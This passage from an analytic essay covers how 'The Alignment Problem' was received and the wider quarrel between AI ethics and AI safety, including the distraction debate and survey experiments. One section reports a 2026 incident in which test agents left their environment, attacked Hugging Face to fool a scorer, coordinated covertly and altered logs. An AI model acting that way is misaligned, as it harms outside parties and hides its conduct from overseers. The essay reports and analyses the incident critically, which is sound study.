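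Shah remarked only mildly that Christian does not always make the links to safety research explicit, but the gap is important. Shah filled part of it himself by presenting the simulated creatures that starved among the trees as an example of the "inner alignment" problem. Evolution kept the creatures that reproduced, which happened to be the ones that liked trees, and during their lives they pursued trees, not reproduction. Safety researchers worry that training could similarly leave an AI system with an aim of its own that matches its designers' aim only in the conditions where they trained it.

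This worry differs from the problem in CoastRunners, where the boat's designers rewarded a bad proxy. With inner alignment, the designers could reward exactly the right thing and still end up with a system that pursues a different goal. A newcomer who reads the story of the trees without Shah's explanation could easily miss this distinction, and with it one of the safety community's main reasons for expecting trouble from more capable systems.

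Shah also praised the pneumonia model, from the part of the book closest to AI ethics, as one of the best examples he had seen of the benefits of transparency. In the passage he reproduced, the researcher Rich Caruana returns to the problem some twenty years later with a model whose reasoning people can read. Besides the rule about asthma, it has learned that chest pain, heart disease and being over 100 are good for pneumonia patients, all for the same reason. If Caruana's team had removed only the asthma rule from the original neural network, the other errors would have stayed hidden.

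This supports Christian's hunch better than the presence of both subjects in one book does. A hospital needs to know what a model has learned before trusting it with patients. A safety researcher needs to know the same about more powerful systems, for much the same reason, and neither has to accept the other's view of the future.

The pseudonymous Lsusr, whose LessWrong review defended word embeddings as accurate, approached the book with hostility. Lsusr works in machine learning and read it looking for factual errors and omissions, but several times found that Christian addressed an apparent omission a few pages later. The review calls the book fantastic "in all respects", an admission made "through gritted teeth". A commenter who had also reviewed the book described the same experience with COMPAS. He had made a batch of notes on the case in the program's favour before finding that Christian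 made that case some pages later.

LessWrong, a centre of the safety community, paid for Lsusr's review. The forum had an obvious interest in the subject, but the money did not come from the publisher. Lsusr also set out to find mistakes, which makes the review more useful as evidence than one by a reviewer who was sympathetic from the start.

Lsusr explained the initial hostility in a comment. Much of what people said about AI safety in private conversation had seemed ungrounded in reality, and Lsusr had expected the same from Christian, but most of the ideas in the book had passed practical tests. Lsusr also kept hearing an argument that assumed a superintelligent machine must try to rearrange the world to suit a goal. Lsusr could imagine a superintelligent machine that did not, and thought the argument for catastrophe failed if such a machine was possible. The tested ideas restored some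 of Lsusr's respect for the field, but they did not show why superintelligence must come with such a goal, and Lsusr still held this objection after reading and praising the book.

Lsusr also drew a lesson from the fairness chapter that few AI ethics scholars would accept. Biased judges have always made decisions about prisoners, Lsusr argues, and replacing them with biased programs is progress because people can debug a program but can't inspect a judge's mind. That benefit depends on someone examining the program, and *Publishers Weekly*, reviewing the same book, pointed out that American courts had widely adopted risk-assessment software without extensive audits.

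The ethics material was contentious even under Lsusr's glowing review on a safety forum, where commenters argued at length about Google's photo software. Lsusr had written that the software labelled Black people "gorilla" because too few of them were in the training data, and had recommended adding more. One commenter replied that the software had also labelled white people as dogs and seals, citing an article by a former technical lead at Google. Another inferred that more photographs would not be enough, because the label was so offensive due to a racist history that no program could learn from pictures. A third pointed out that the former Google employee had given no evidence and no figures for how often either mistake occurred. The commenters then quarrelled about whether journalists report honestly on bias in AI.

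Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, had a different reason for scepticism when he reviewed the book in April 2021. In his experience, most writers who concentrate on present systems overlook how much damage a machine could do if it were clever enough to subjugate people, but he decided that Christian was an exception. McCluskey thought the book encouraged readers to wonder whether present failures were a small part of a larger problem, without being alarmist. Because of this restraint, however, he could not tell how serious Christian thought the threat was.

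McCluskey had small complaints, mostly about the ethics material. He noted that a program with its gender bias removed accepted "grandmothered in" as readily as "grandfathered in". He also discussed Christian's example of the word "rabbi", which is gendered by definition in an Orthodox community but not in a Reform one. Anyone removing gender bias from an embedding has to choose between the two communities' usages, so a list of gendered words cannot be neutral.

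McCluskey also disliked one of Christian's few proposals for regulation, which would let users see and change any model of their preferences. Christian's example was a recovering alcoholic who does not want to see advertisements for alcohol. McCluskey would have liked to tell Facebook to stop showing him food made with the wrong kind of eggs, but he expected such a rule to make the company simplify its models until users could understand them, which would make the advertisements worse. He was glad the book contained little advice of this sort, while Dignum wanted more attention to social remedies, but both recommended it.

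### The book as an introduction to AI risk

Several readers in the effective altruism movement judged the book by how well it would introduce others to the subject. McCluskey thought it an excellent first book on AI risk for almost anyone. On the movement's forum, the ranked reading list *50+ EA-relevant books your doctor doesn't want you to know about* suggests it might be a better introduction than *Superintelligence* or *Human Compatible*. The compiler still ranked it fairly low, doubting that it would be of much use to anyone who had already read the equivalent of about four books on AI risk.

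A contributor to *Recommendations for non-technical books on AI*, another discussion in the movement, found Christian's book less detailed and less rigorous than Bostrom's or Russell's, but would still give it to a beginner because it is much easier to digest. *Books about AI safety* recommends it more narrowly, to people with some interest in machine learning.

These readers treated the book as the "on-ramp" that Christian had told Wiblin and Harris he wanted it to be. Their recommendations are good evidence that people already worried about AI risk found it convenient to lend, but not that it persuaded the people who borrowed it, because those recommending it had made up their minds before they read it. Wiblin and Harris took listeners through the six later chapters in order and skipped the first three, where Christian had put the material on bias for the sake of newcomers.

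### Endorsements

Publishers usually collect endorsements before a book comes out, often from people the author knows, and print only the good ones. Cathy O'Neil's praise seems to be one of these endorsements. Polhemus mentioned it on 21 October 2020, fifteen days after publication, and booksellers include it among the promotional quotations. It is therefore weaker evidence of how AI ethics scholars responded than Dignum's review is, even though O'Neil was influential with the public.

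Her wording is more informative than the fact that she praised the book. Abbey's, an Australian bookseller, prints a full version in which O'Neil calls the book a masterful survey of "the 'AI fairness' community", including its "quandaries and limitations". Other endorsers had something else in mind:

| Endorser | Position | How they described the book |
|---|---|---|
| Cathy O'Neil | Author of *Weapons of Math Destruction* | A survey of the AI fairness community |
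| Jaan Tallinn | Cofounder of the Future of Life Institute | The road humanity has taken to create its own successor |
| Stuart Russell | Head of CHAI | A tour of the ways AI goes wrong and people's attempts to fix it |
| James Barrat | Author of *Our Final Invention* | The best book on the problems of governing AI safely |
| Martin Rees | Cosmologist who cofounded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge | A balanced account of AI's scope and limits, free of hype |

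O'Neil's and Tallinn's endorsements hardly seem to be about the same book. O'Neil's fits *Prophecy* well but leaves out the other two parts, while Tallinn's doesn't address courts or hiring. Christian's web page omits Tallinn's words about a successor, though such lists normally trim endorsements. Russell's description, which Prince Books prints under "Praise for", covers the book's whole range, but as head of CHAI he was the endorser with the closest ties to the book.

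### Reviews from outside the two communities

The general press was friendly too. *Publishers Weekly*, a trade magazine, called the book "riveting and deeply complex" in July 2020 and found Christian's view that the conclusions need not be grim refreshing. The review gave face recognition and risk assessment as examples of what can go wrong and did not mention extinction. In an October 2020 review for the *Wall Street Journal* (excerpted on Book Marks), David Shaywitz called the book "nuanced and captivating" and took from it a warning about what people value but cannot easily measure.

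Later reviewers applied the book to their own professions. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review concerned with the future of jobs, says that people are not yet ready to entrust their fates to models or the systems that use them. Grabb, writing for forensic psychiatrists, wanted his colleagues to ask how an AI agent would respond to a suicidal patient, and how much reasoning they should demand from a program that recommends committing someone to hospital.

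Benjamin Zeskind, an American military lawyer, made the fullest use of the book in the Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem* (2025). His subject was lethal autonomous weapons, which Christian barely mentions. Zeskind took something from each of the three parts:

- From *Prophecy*, he took the warning that a model trained on data can predict the future only if the future resembles the past. A war in the South China Sea would not resemble the war in Ukraine, so the data for a weapon would always be out of date.
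- From *Agency*, he took the problem of rewards. A program that earned points for staying alive in a video game might stand still in a safe place for ever. Programmers would find it much harder to write a reward for a commander's intentions, which can change with a single phone call, or for the legal duty to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage.
- From *Normativity*, he took the principle that an uncertain system should avoid actions it cannot reverse.

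Zeskind also asked who would answer for the mistakes of a machine that acts on its own and can kill. The question of who is responsible comes from AI ethics, but this kind of machine is closer to the concerns of AI safety. His argument does not depend on superintelligence. It shows that the two subjects can be usefully joined, at least by a reader with a single practical decision to make. Few reviewers in either community attempted anything like it.

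### The absence of an attack

A search for hostile reviews of *The Alignment Problem* found none by AI ethics scholars or existential-risk writers. The closest is Melanie Mitchell's complaint that Christian understated the gap between teaching a robot a backflip and teaching it kindness. Her objection concerns one claim about reward learning, and she did not extend it to his treatment of bias. LaCroix's textbook is more a competing account than a response to Christian's.

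The lack of attacks on the book is weak evidence of agreement with it. On the ethics side, the direct reception consists of one review and one endorsement, and two people cannot represent a field. AI ethics scholars publish mainly in conference proceedings, which have little room for book reviews, and a scholar who found the book misguided could ignore it. The timing also matters, because Shah, McCluskey and Dignum all wrote before ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. At the time they wrote, far fewer people outside the two communities had an opinion about AI and extinction.

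The good reviews are evidence that Christian described the research fairly. Shah knew the safety literature well enough to catch a distortion, Lsusr looked for one, and O'Neil specifically praised his account of the fairness community's limitations. They would probably have reviewed the book more harshly if he had misrepresented either field.

It is unclear whether the book brought the fields any closer. Evidence that it did would be an AI ethics scholar who took catastrophe more seriously after reading it, or a safety researcher who went on to work on discrimination. Shah, Lsusr and McCluskey reported no such change in themselves, and Dignum's later book suggests that the fields stayed apart.

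## The ethics objection that joining the subjects lends credit to speculative risk

The AI ethics scholars who object most strongly to joining the two subjects were not reviewing Christian. They were writing about journalists, donors, companies and governments. Their common worry is that catastrophic risk gains a respectability it has not earned. Written out as an argument about joined accounts, this legitimation claim has four premises:

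1. Researchers have documented present harms, such as the unequal error rates of COMPAS.
2. Nobody has documented an AI catastrophe, and the case for expecting one rests on theory.
3. When a writer presents both as one problem, readers give the theory some of the standing of the documented cases.
4. AI developers and their funders gain from this, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and its makers sound like the people to consult about it.

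The first premise is secure. The third is a claim about readers, which these critics argue for but have not measured. Christian's own remarks partly support it, since he put the bias chapters first so that readers would later expect the same sort of failure on a larger scale. But readers who draw that inference are not necessarily misled, because a crack in a small bridge is evidence about a larger bridge of the same design. The critics therefore need a reason to think that the larger-scale systems differ in design from those in the bias chapters.

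Critics have complained that accounts joining fairness and alignment invent a shared history, that they turn questions about power into technical questions, and that the evidence for catastrophe is weak. These three complaints are easy to confuse, but each has to be judged separately. AI safety researchers could be right about the danger despite their field having a disreputable past, and even if the danger were certain, engineers would not be entitled to choose the remedy alone.

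### Whether the two were ever one field

In July 2023 Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, published an essay called "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". She objected to describing AI ethics and AI safety as two halves of a divided field, arguing that they had never been a single field.

Timnit Gebru's memories fit this account. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias and founded the research institute DAIR to counter the influence of large technology companies on AI. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a live event, she recalled learning more than ten years earlier that effective altruists considered AI the most important thing to work on. An acquaintance told her that even a tiny chance of a machine wiping out humanity outweighed other concerns, because so many people might live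 in the future. Gebru thought this was ridiculous. At the time, most AI researchers laughed at such ideas, and she could avoid the people who held them.

The safety community also built its own institutions, which Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA described at a Stanford workshop in November 2023 (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*). They include online forums, careers advice, forecasting platforms, prize competitions and nonprofits with effective altruist funding. One forum accepts contributions only from people its moderators consider experts, and serves as a substitute for a journal. Ahmed thought AI ethics scholars could learn from this community-building.

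Bender's history is sound, but it does not contradict Christian. Christian described two communities "colliding" in 2016, so he also thought they had started apart. He claimed that they had arrived at the same problem, which people can do from different directions.

The philosopher Alice Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, argues that the usual history of effective altruism leaves out the movement's roots in AI circles. In that history, Toby Ord and William MacAskill took up an argument about global poverty that Peter Singer had made in 1972. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote about "effective altruism" online in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill gave their movement the name. If Crary is right, some effective altruists feared intelligent machines from the start, rather than arriving at that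 fear by comparing causes.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the most ambitious argument of this kind in a 2024 paper for the journal *First Monday*. They were writing about the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could perform any intellectual task. They attribute it to a bundle of seven overlapping movements, which they call TESCREAL:

- **Transhumanism** aims to use technology to surpass the human body and mind.
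- **Extropianism** was the first organised transhumanist movement.
- **Singularitarianism** centres on a machine that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence.
- **Cosmism** adds the hope of colonising space and re-engineering the universe.
- **Rationalism** aims to improve human reasoning.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism** supply the moral case, and longtermists give special weight to the far future.

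*The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, sets out the historical links. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and genetic engineering later made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres see the hope for AGI as a continuation of this project. They point to people who belong to several of the TESCREAL movements, to shared expectations of paradise or doom, and to prominent members' approval of Charles Murray's work on race and intelligence. They accept that many people working on AGI do not hold these beliefs.

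In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label is informative. Jaiswal's list of the movements' wealthy supporters includes both Jaan Tallinn, who endorsed Christian's book, and Marc Andreessen, an investor who opposes slowing AI down. Torres's explanation is that "doomers" and "accelerationists" want the same technological utopia but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. For a legislator deciding whether to restrict AI, however, that disagreement matters more than the shared goal.

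Even if critics have traced the warning's origins correctly, those origins do not make it false. Francis Galton founded eugenics and also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to study discrimination. Someone who finds transhumanism repellent can still assess Bostrom's argument that a machine would avoid being switched off and test it as AI systems begin to pursue goals over longer periods.

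The history matters more for deciding what counts as a catastrophe. Existential risk covers lost prospects as well as extinction, so someone who hopes for digital minds across the galaxy will see losses that other people would not. Torres pointed out at the Truthdig event that Bostrom's first paper on existential risk defined it in transhumanist terms. Readers of an account that joins the two subjects can reasonably ask whose idea of the future it assumes, though they can judge whether a machine might kill everyone without knowing the answer.

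### Who gains from the warning

Gebru had already criticised the money behind AI safety in her 2022 *Wired* essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*. We Count's library entry summarises the essay as an analysis of how effective altruism shaped the AI research agenda and created a race to develop harmful systems. She objects to a movement and its donations, not to books that explain bias and alignment together. At the Truthdig event, she gave Anthropic as an example of a company that had received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists. She said people with these beliefs now led the funding and creation of such companies, and that this was preventing her from doing her own job.

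The TESCREAL paper also explains how the language of safety protects developers. Gebru and Torres argue that a company claiming to guard humanity against future AI can call itself a safety organisation while it releases unsafe products, centralises power and escapes responsibility for harm it has already caused. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, makes a related point in *The AGI Mythology*. It describes how companies such as OpenAI took up the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing.

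None of this yet shows that evidence of biased software makes catastrophe more credible. Brian Chen, then policy director of the research institute Data & Society, comes closest to that point in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), a response to a speech given by Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, on 1 November 2023. Harris asked governments to consider "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and vulnerable communities. Like Christian, she put both kinds of harm under one name. Many people applauded her for including current harms, but Chen distrusted the name and objected that the speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

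Developers have an interest in making their products seem powerful, but a warning can also cost them money if governments act on it. *We are fighting a shared battle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the actions needed to prevent harm from AI are broadly similar whether or not people care about extinction. It calls for a coalition of people who disagree about how AI will cause harm.

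Whether the warning helps or hurts developers therefore depends on the rules that follow from it. In Carnegie Council's *Linguistics, Automated Systems, & the Power of AI, with Emily M. Bender* (2024), Bender said that OpenAI should be liable for everything that comes out of ChatGPT, including libel and dangerous medical information. Such a rule would give companies a reason to prevent present harms, and perhaps larger ones. Letting a few large companies judge their own systems would be much closer to what Gebru fears.

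### When power becomes an engineering problem

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe approached the subject through accidents in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which they wrote at the AI Now Institute and posted in 2024, although it cites nothing later than 2020. The paper critiques a list of problems that Amodei, Olah and colleagues published in 2016. In that list, an accident means that designers had an objective in mind but their system produced harmful and unexpected results. Raji and Dobbe took three of the problems and looked for real cases of each.

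The first was safe exploration, the problem of preventing harm while a system is still learning. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Although this looks like the inadequate supervision that safety researchers had already described, American transport investigators found that Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and attributed the crash to the company's "inadequate safety culture".

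A Tesla driver died in Florida in 2016 when his car's autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. Investigators found that he had relied too heavily on the automation and that the car had no effective way to keep him engaged. Safety researchers want machines that people can interrupt, and the driver could have taken control at any time, but the theoretical work on off switches assumes a person who is ready to use one.

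For the second problem, avoiding side effects, Raji and Dobbe chose Netflix as their example. The company ran a contest to improve its recommendations, and a class action lawsuit accused it of exposing customers' private viewing records. Netflix's interest in better recommendations conflicted with its subscribers' interest in privacy, and Raji and Dobbe doubted that the company would have compromised without the threat of legal liability. They also listed harms that occur before a system does anything, such as poor pay for the people who label data and the use of millions of faces to train recognition software.

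Their third case was IBM's Watson, on which a cancer centre in Houston spent $62 million over five years. The problem was scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system when checking its work properly is too expensive or difficult. Privacy law kept Watson from using patient records, so it learned from official guidelines and medical journals. Regulators then quickly approved a drug for tumours with a particular mutation, based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines for lung cancer, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions.

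Watson fits the start of Christian's story well, because published guidance was a poor proxy for experience with patients. Raji and Dobbe accept that the safety vocabulary captures a range of real problems, but object that it concentrates on what developers control, such as the reward and the training, and neglects managers, users and people with no say in the design. We cannot tell from four selected cases how often accidents have these other causes. The two crashes do show that a safety feature can exist, and even work as intended, without saving anyone.

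Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a similar case in "AI safety on whose terms?", published in *Science* in 2023. Lazar's lab writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrowly technical approach and called for "sociotechnical" safety, which considers an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. They criticised how people pursue AI safety but still wanted more of it. Lazar co-organised the Stanford workshop, which brought safety researchers and ethics scholars together. In his opening remarks, he said the best hope was to combine deep technical work with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

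One speaker there, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, drew an argument about power from the safety community's own mathematics. He and Simon Zhuang had proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that whatever a machine's reward leaves out can get worse without limit. At the workshop he applied the same proof to a case where different people care about different things and the machine ignores whatever matters to those who are excluded.

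Suppose a website has ten moderators for each of three languages but counts complaints in only two of them. A program that assigns the moderators can improve its score by moving them away from the third language until none are left. People who use that language then end up worse off than before the company began optimising.

Some audience members noted that the proof assumes the things people care about are independent. If the same abusive posts circulate in all three languages, removing them in two might protect speakers of the third. Where the assumption roughly holds, though, this is a shared mechanism that people can test, whatever they think of effective altruism. It also gives safety researchers a reason to ask who chose the proxy.

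Two companies have tried asking more people what rules their models should follow. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a language model. A model trained on the public's principles performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed less bias on a standard test, though the differences were small. Google DeepMind held focus groups with women, African Americans, Latinos and Southeast Asian Americans, and arrived at rules that differed in important ways from those written by developers. In discussion, the audience questioned how much legitimacy a leading AI developer could give its own process, particularly as its researchers still turned what the focus groups said into rules. These experiments show that it matters whom a company consults, but the company still decides whom to consult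 and what to do with the answers.

The argument over technical framing has continued. The first *International AI Safety Report*, led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recognised the need to consider safety across a whole system, according to *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a paper on the limits of training models with human feedback. Dobbe (2025) was not satisfied and titled his response *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*.

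### Whether the risks are still speculative

Events could change the force of the complaint about evidence more than that of the other complaints. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas recount that critics of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development said it gave too much attention to speculative risks. Gebru and Torres also doubt that anyone could gather the right evidence. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application but cannot appropriately test an undefined one such as AGI for safety. Bender applied the point to present language models, using Gebru's phrase "everything machines". Nobody can check how well a system does at everything in the way that engineers can check a translation program's translations.

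The difficulty of testing general-purpose systems is a good reason to distrust a company that says its system is safe, but it should not reassure anyone about catastrophe, because tests that cannot establish safety also cannot rule out danger. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems with a defined purpose. They are closer to the safety community on the difficulty of testing general systems than their account of that community's origins suggests.

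In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models when AI agents running on them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *'Warning shots' for AI*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted several days. They were looking for information that would help them fool the program scoring the test. They also tampered with activity logs to cover their tracks, and partly succeeded.

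OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published separate technical reports in the same week in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe agents using an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, a critical essay that draws on both reports, notes that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased internal model. The tendency evidently varied between the two models, though the percentage alone does not show whether greater ability or different training was responsible.

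The METR investigators came from the safety side, and their access was limited. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and OpenAI could redact what they wrote. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

The incident is much stronger evidence of reward hacking than the CoastRunners boat, which never left its game. These agents pursued a score by attacking a company that had no part in the test, so critics can no longer call that kind of failure speculative. The attempts to alter the logs are weaker evidence for the fourth step in Christian's story, where a system gains reasons to resist correction. Hiding misconduct makes correction harder, but hiding from a monitor during a test falls far short of preventing people from ever shutting a system down.

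The reports do not show that AI could cause human extinction. The agents damaged the security of computer systems during a test that rewarded hacking. Their behaviour does not show whether such agents would seek power outside a test, or could keep it if people were determined to stop them. METR wants investigations into whether agents would have behaved even worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether a developer's remedies address the causes. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

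Researchers on the ethics side rejected the headlines about rogue machines. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, gave the fullest response in the institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*. She said that OpenAI had neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the incident. She argued that talk of autonomy and intent was "a convenient framing" because it excused the company while making its models look extremely powerful. Her argument applies the fourth premise of the legitimation claim to a real event.

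Khlaaf's explanation is compatible with reward hacking. Uber's software failed to identify a pedestrian, and Uber's managers failed to supervise the people meant to catch such failures. OpenAI could likewise have both trained agents that exploit a scoring system and neglected to contain them. Platformer reported in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that OpenAI announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring after its investigation.

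Her denial that the models have autonomy or intent does less to weaken the safety argument. Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, also denied that the model had gone rogue "in the sci-fi sense", but he said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that it had treated the internet as one more obstacle between it and its goal. Bostrom's and Russell's arguments don't depend on a machine that rebels, and an engineer who rejects the word "intent" still has to stop a machine that keeps optimising.

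## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

Someone who accepts that AI might cause a catastrophe can still think people talk about it too much, because time that journalists and legislators spend on extinction might otherwise go to biased software or badly paid workers. This distraction claim is about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it.

### The pause letter and the reply

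The claim became prominent through a quarrel over an open letter. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. By early May more than 27,000 people had signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk.

The letter came close to joining fairness and alignment in one account. It asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda, automate away their jobs and risk losing control of civilisation. As evidence that AI can pose profound risks, it cited *The Alignment Problem*, books by Bostrom and Russell, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

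Gebru and her "Stochastic Parrots" co-authors answered the letter on 31 March in a statement published by her institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They called it "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" while companies exploited workers, took data on a massive scale and concentrated power in a few hands. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model designs. Margaret Mitchell made the same complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

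The four authors exaggerated when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. It did raise propaganda, and they had themselves welcomed its proposal on watermarks. But they were right about its emphasis, since its main demand concerned only the most powerful future systems and it left out exploited workers. Mentioning both kinds of harm evidently does not satisfy a critic who thinks one of them determines the priorities.

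The worry predates the letter. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, a humanities scholar remarked that Bostrom and Max Tegmark had filled their books with "wonderful stories". The scholar said that such stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean superintelligence is the greatest risk.

After the letter, the claim spread well beyond AI ethics. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* later criticised, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, also said that current problems deserved full attention and that predictions about future AI were speculative. His support complicates the argument that talk of extinction serves AI companies, because he worked for one and wanted less of it.

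### What would count as a distraction

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, define the distraction argument as the claim that a focus on existential risk diverts finite talent, funding and attention from present harms. They call the result "deferred justice", because people who suffer those harms have to wait until speculative ones are addressed. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that this diversion happens because people and institutions have finite attention, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it.

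Finite attention is not enough to prove the claim. Suppose a newspaper has room for ten technology stories a week. An article about extinction distracts from present harms if it replaces one about face recognition, but not if it replaces a review of a new phone. The claim therefore needs a budget that is fixed for AI harms in particular, and evidence that talk of extinction moved part of it. At least four budgets could be at stake:

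| Version | Who holds the budget | What a distraction would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | Individual people | They worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction |
| Press coverage | Editors and reporters | They publish less about present harms than they otherwise would |
| Policy effort | Legislators and officials | They drop or delay rules on present harms |
| Money | Donors and companies | They move funds away from work on present harms |

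Talk of extinction could draw legislators' attention away from present harms without affecting the public's. For example, voters might worry about biased software as much as ever while a parliamentary committee devotes its only hearing on AI to superintelligence.

### Experiments on public concern

The best evidence concerns the first version. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through the survey platform Prolific and balanced for ideology and gender. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

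| | Date in 2024 | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February | 3,000 Americans |
| Study 2 | 21 May | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| Study 3 | 13 June | 4,800 Americans |

Each participant in the three main treatment groups read five headlines with their opening texts. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

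Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI on three measures. For "capability", they rated how likely it was that AI would cause a problem or be capable of causing it. For "likelihood", they judged whether the outcome would occur within ten years, and for "impact", how significant it would be if it did. Hoes and Gilardi added the last two measures in Study 2 because they realised that answers to the capability question might mix likelihood with impact.

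The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted p-value accounts for the fact that the researchers tested 69 hypotheses. Without this adjustment, about three or four of the tests would look significant by chance at the usual threshold of 0.05, even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
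| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read the headlines about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing it, as intended. If the headlines had also distracted them from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. Most of these ratings rose slightly instead, though only the rise in Study 1 was clearly more than chance.

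The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the threshold after adjustment. On its own, this fall would suggest that reading about extinction makes present harms seem less serious, but Study 3 did not reproduce it. The unadjusted p-value in Study 3 was 0.45, which implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely among those participants. But Study 3 did not repeat Study 2 exactly. It included no Britons, and its participants rated every statement, whereas those in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind.

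In every group of Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. Some may have given high scores to every serious harm and so been unable to rate extinction much higher.

Hoes described the finding more carefully than the article's title does. In a University of Zurich press release, she said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. Five headlines are also far less exposure than months of news. Participants could rate both kinds of harm a nine, so the ratings did not require them to put one above the other. The first two studies did ask for rankings, which force a choice, but the article gives effect sizes only for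 the ratings.

A later test of messages suggests something similar, though it did not repeat the experiment. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that existential risk was the least effective theme among 1,063 respondents. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for effective messages rather than for harm done by ineffective ones. If warnings of extinction move most people so little, they are unlikely to distract the public much from other concerns, though they could still take up the attention of a minister who believes them.

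### Press coverage

Press coverage has to be measured separately, because editors choose what to publish without considering whether readers can worry about two things at once. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares news before and after ChatGPT's release using semantic frames, the types of situation that particular words evoke. Words such as "risk" and "harm", for example, evoke danger. The share of danger-related frames rose from 1.76% to 2.19%, and the share of warning frames roughly tripled.

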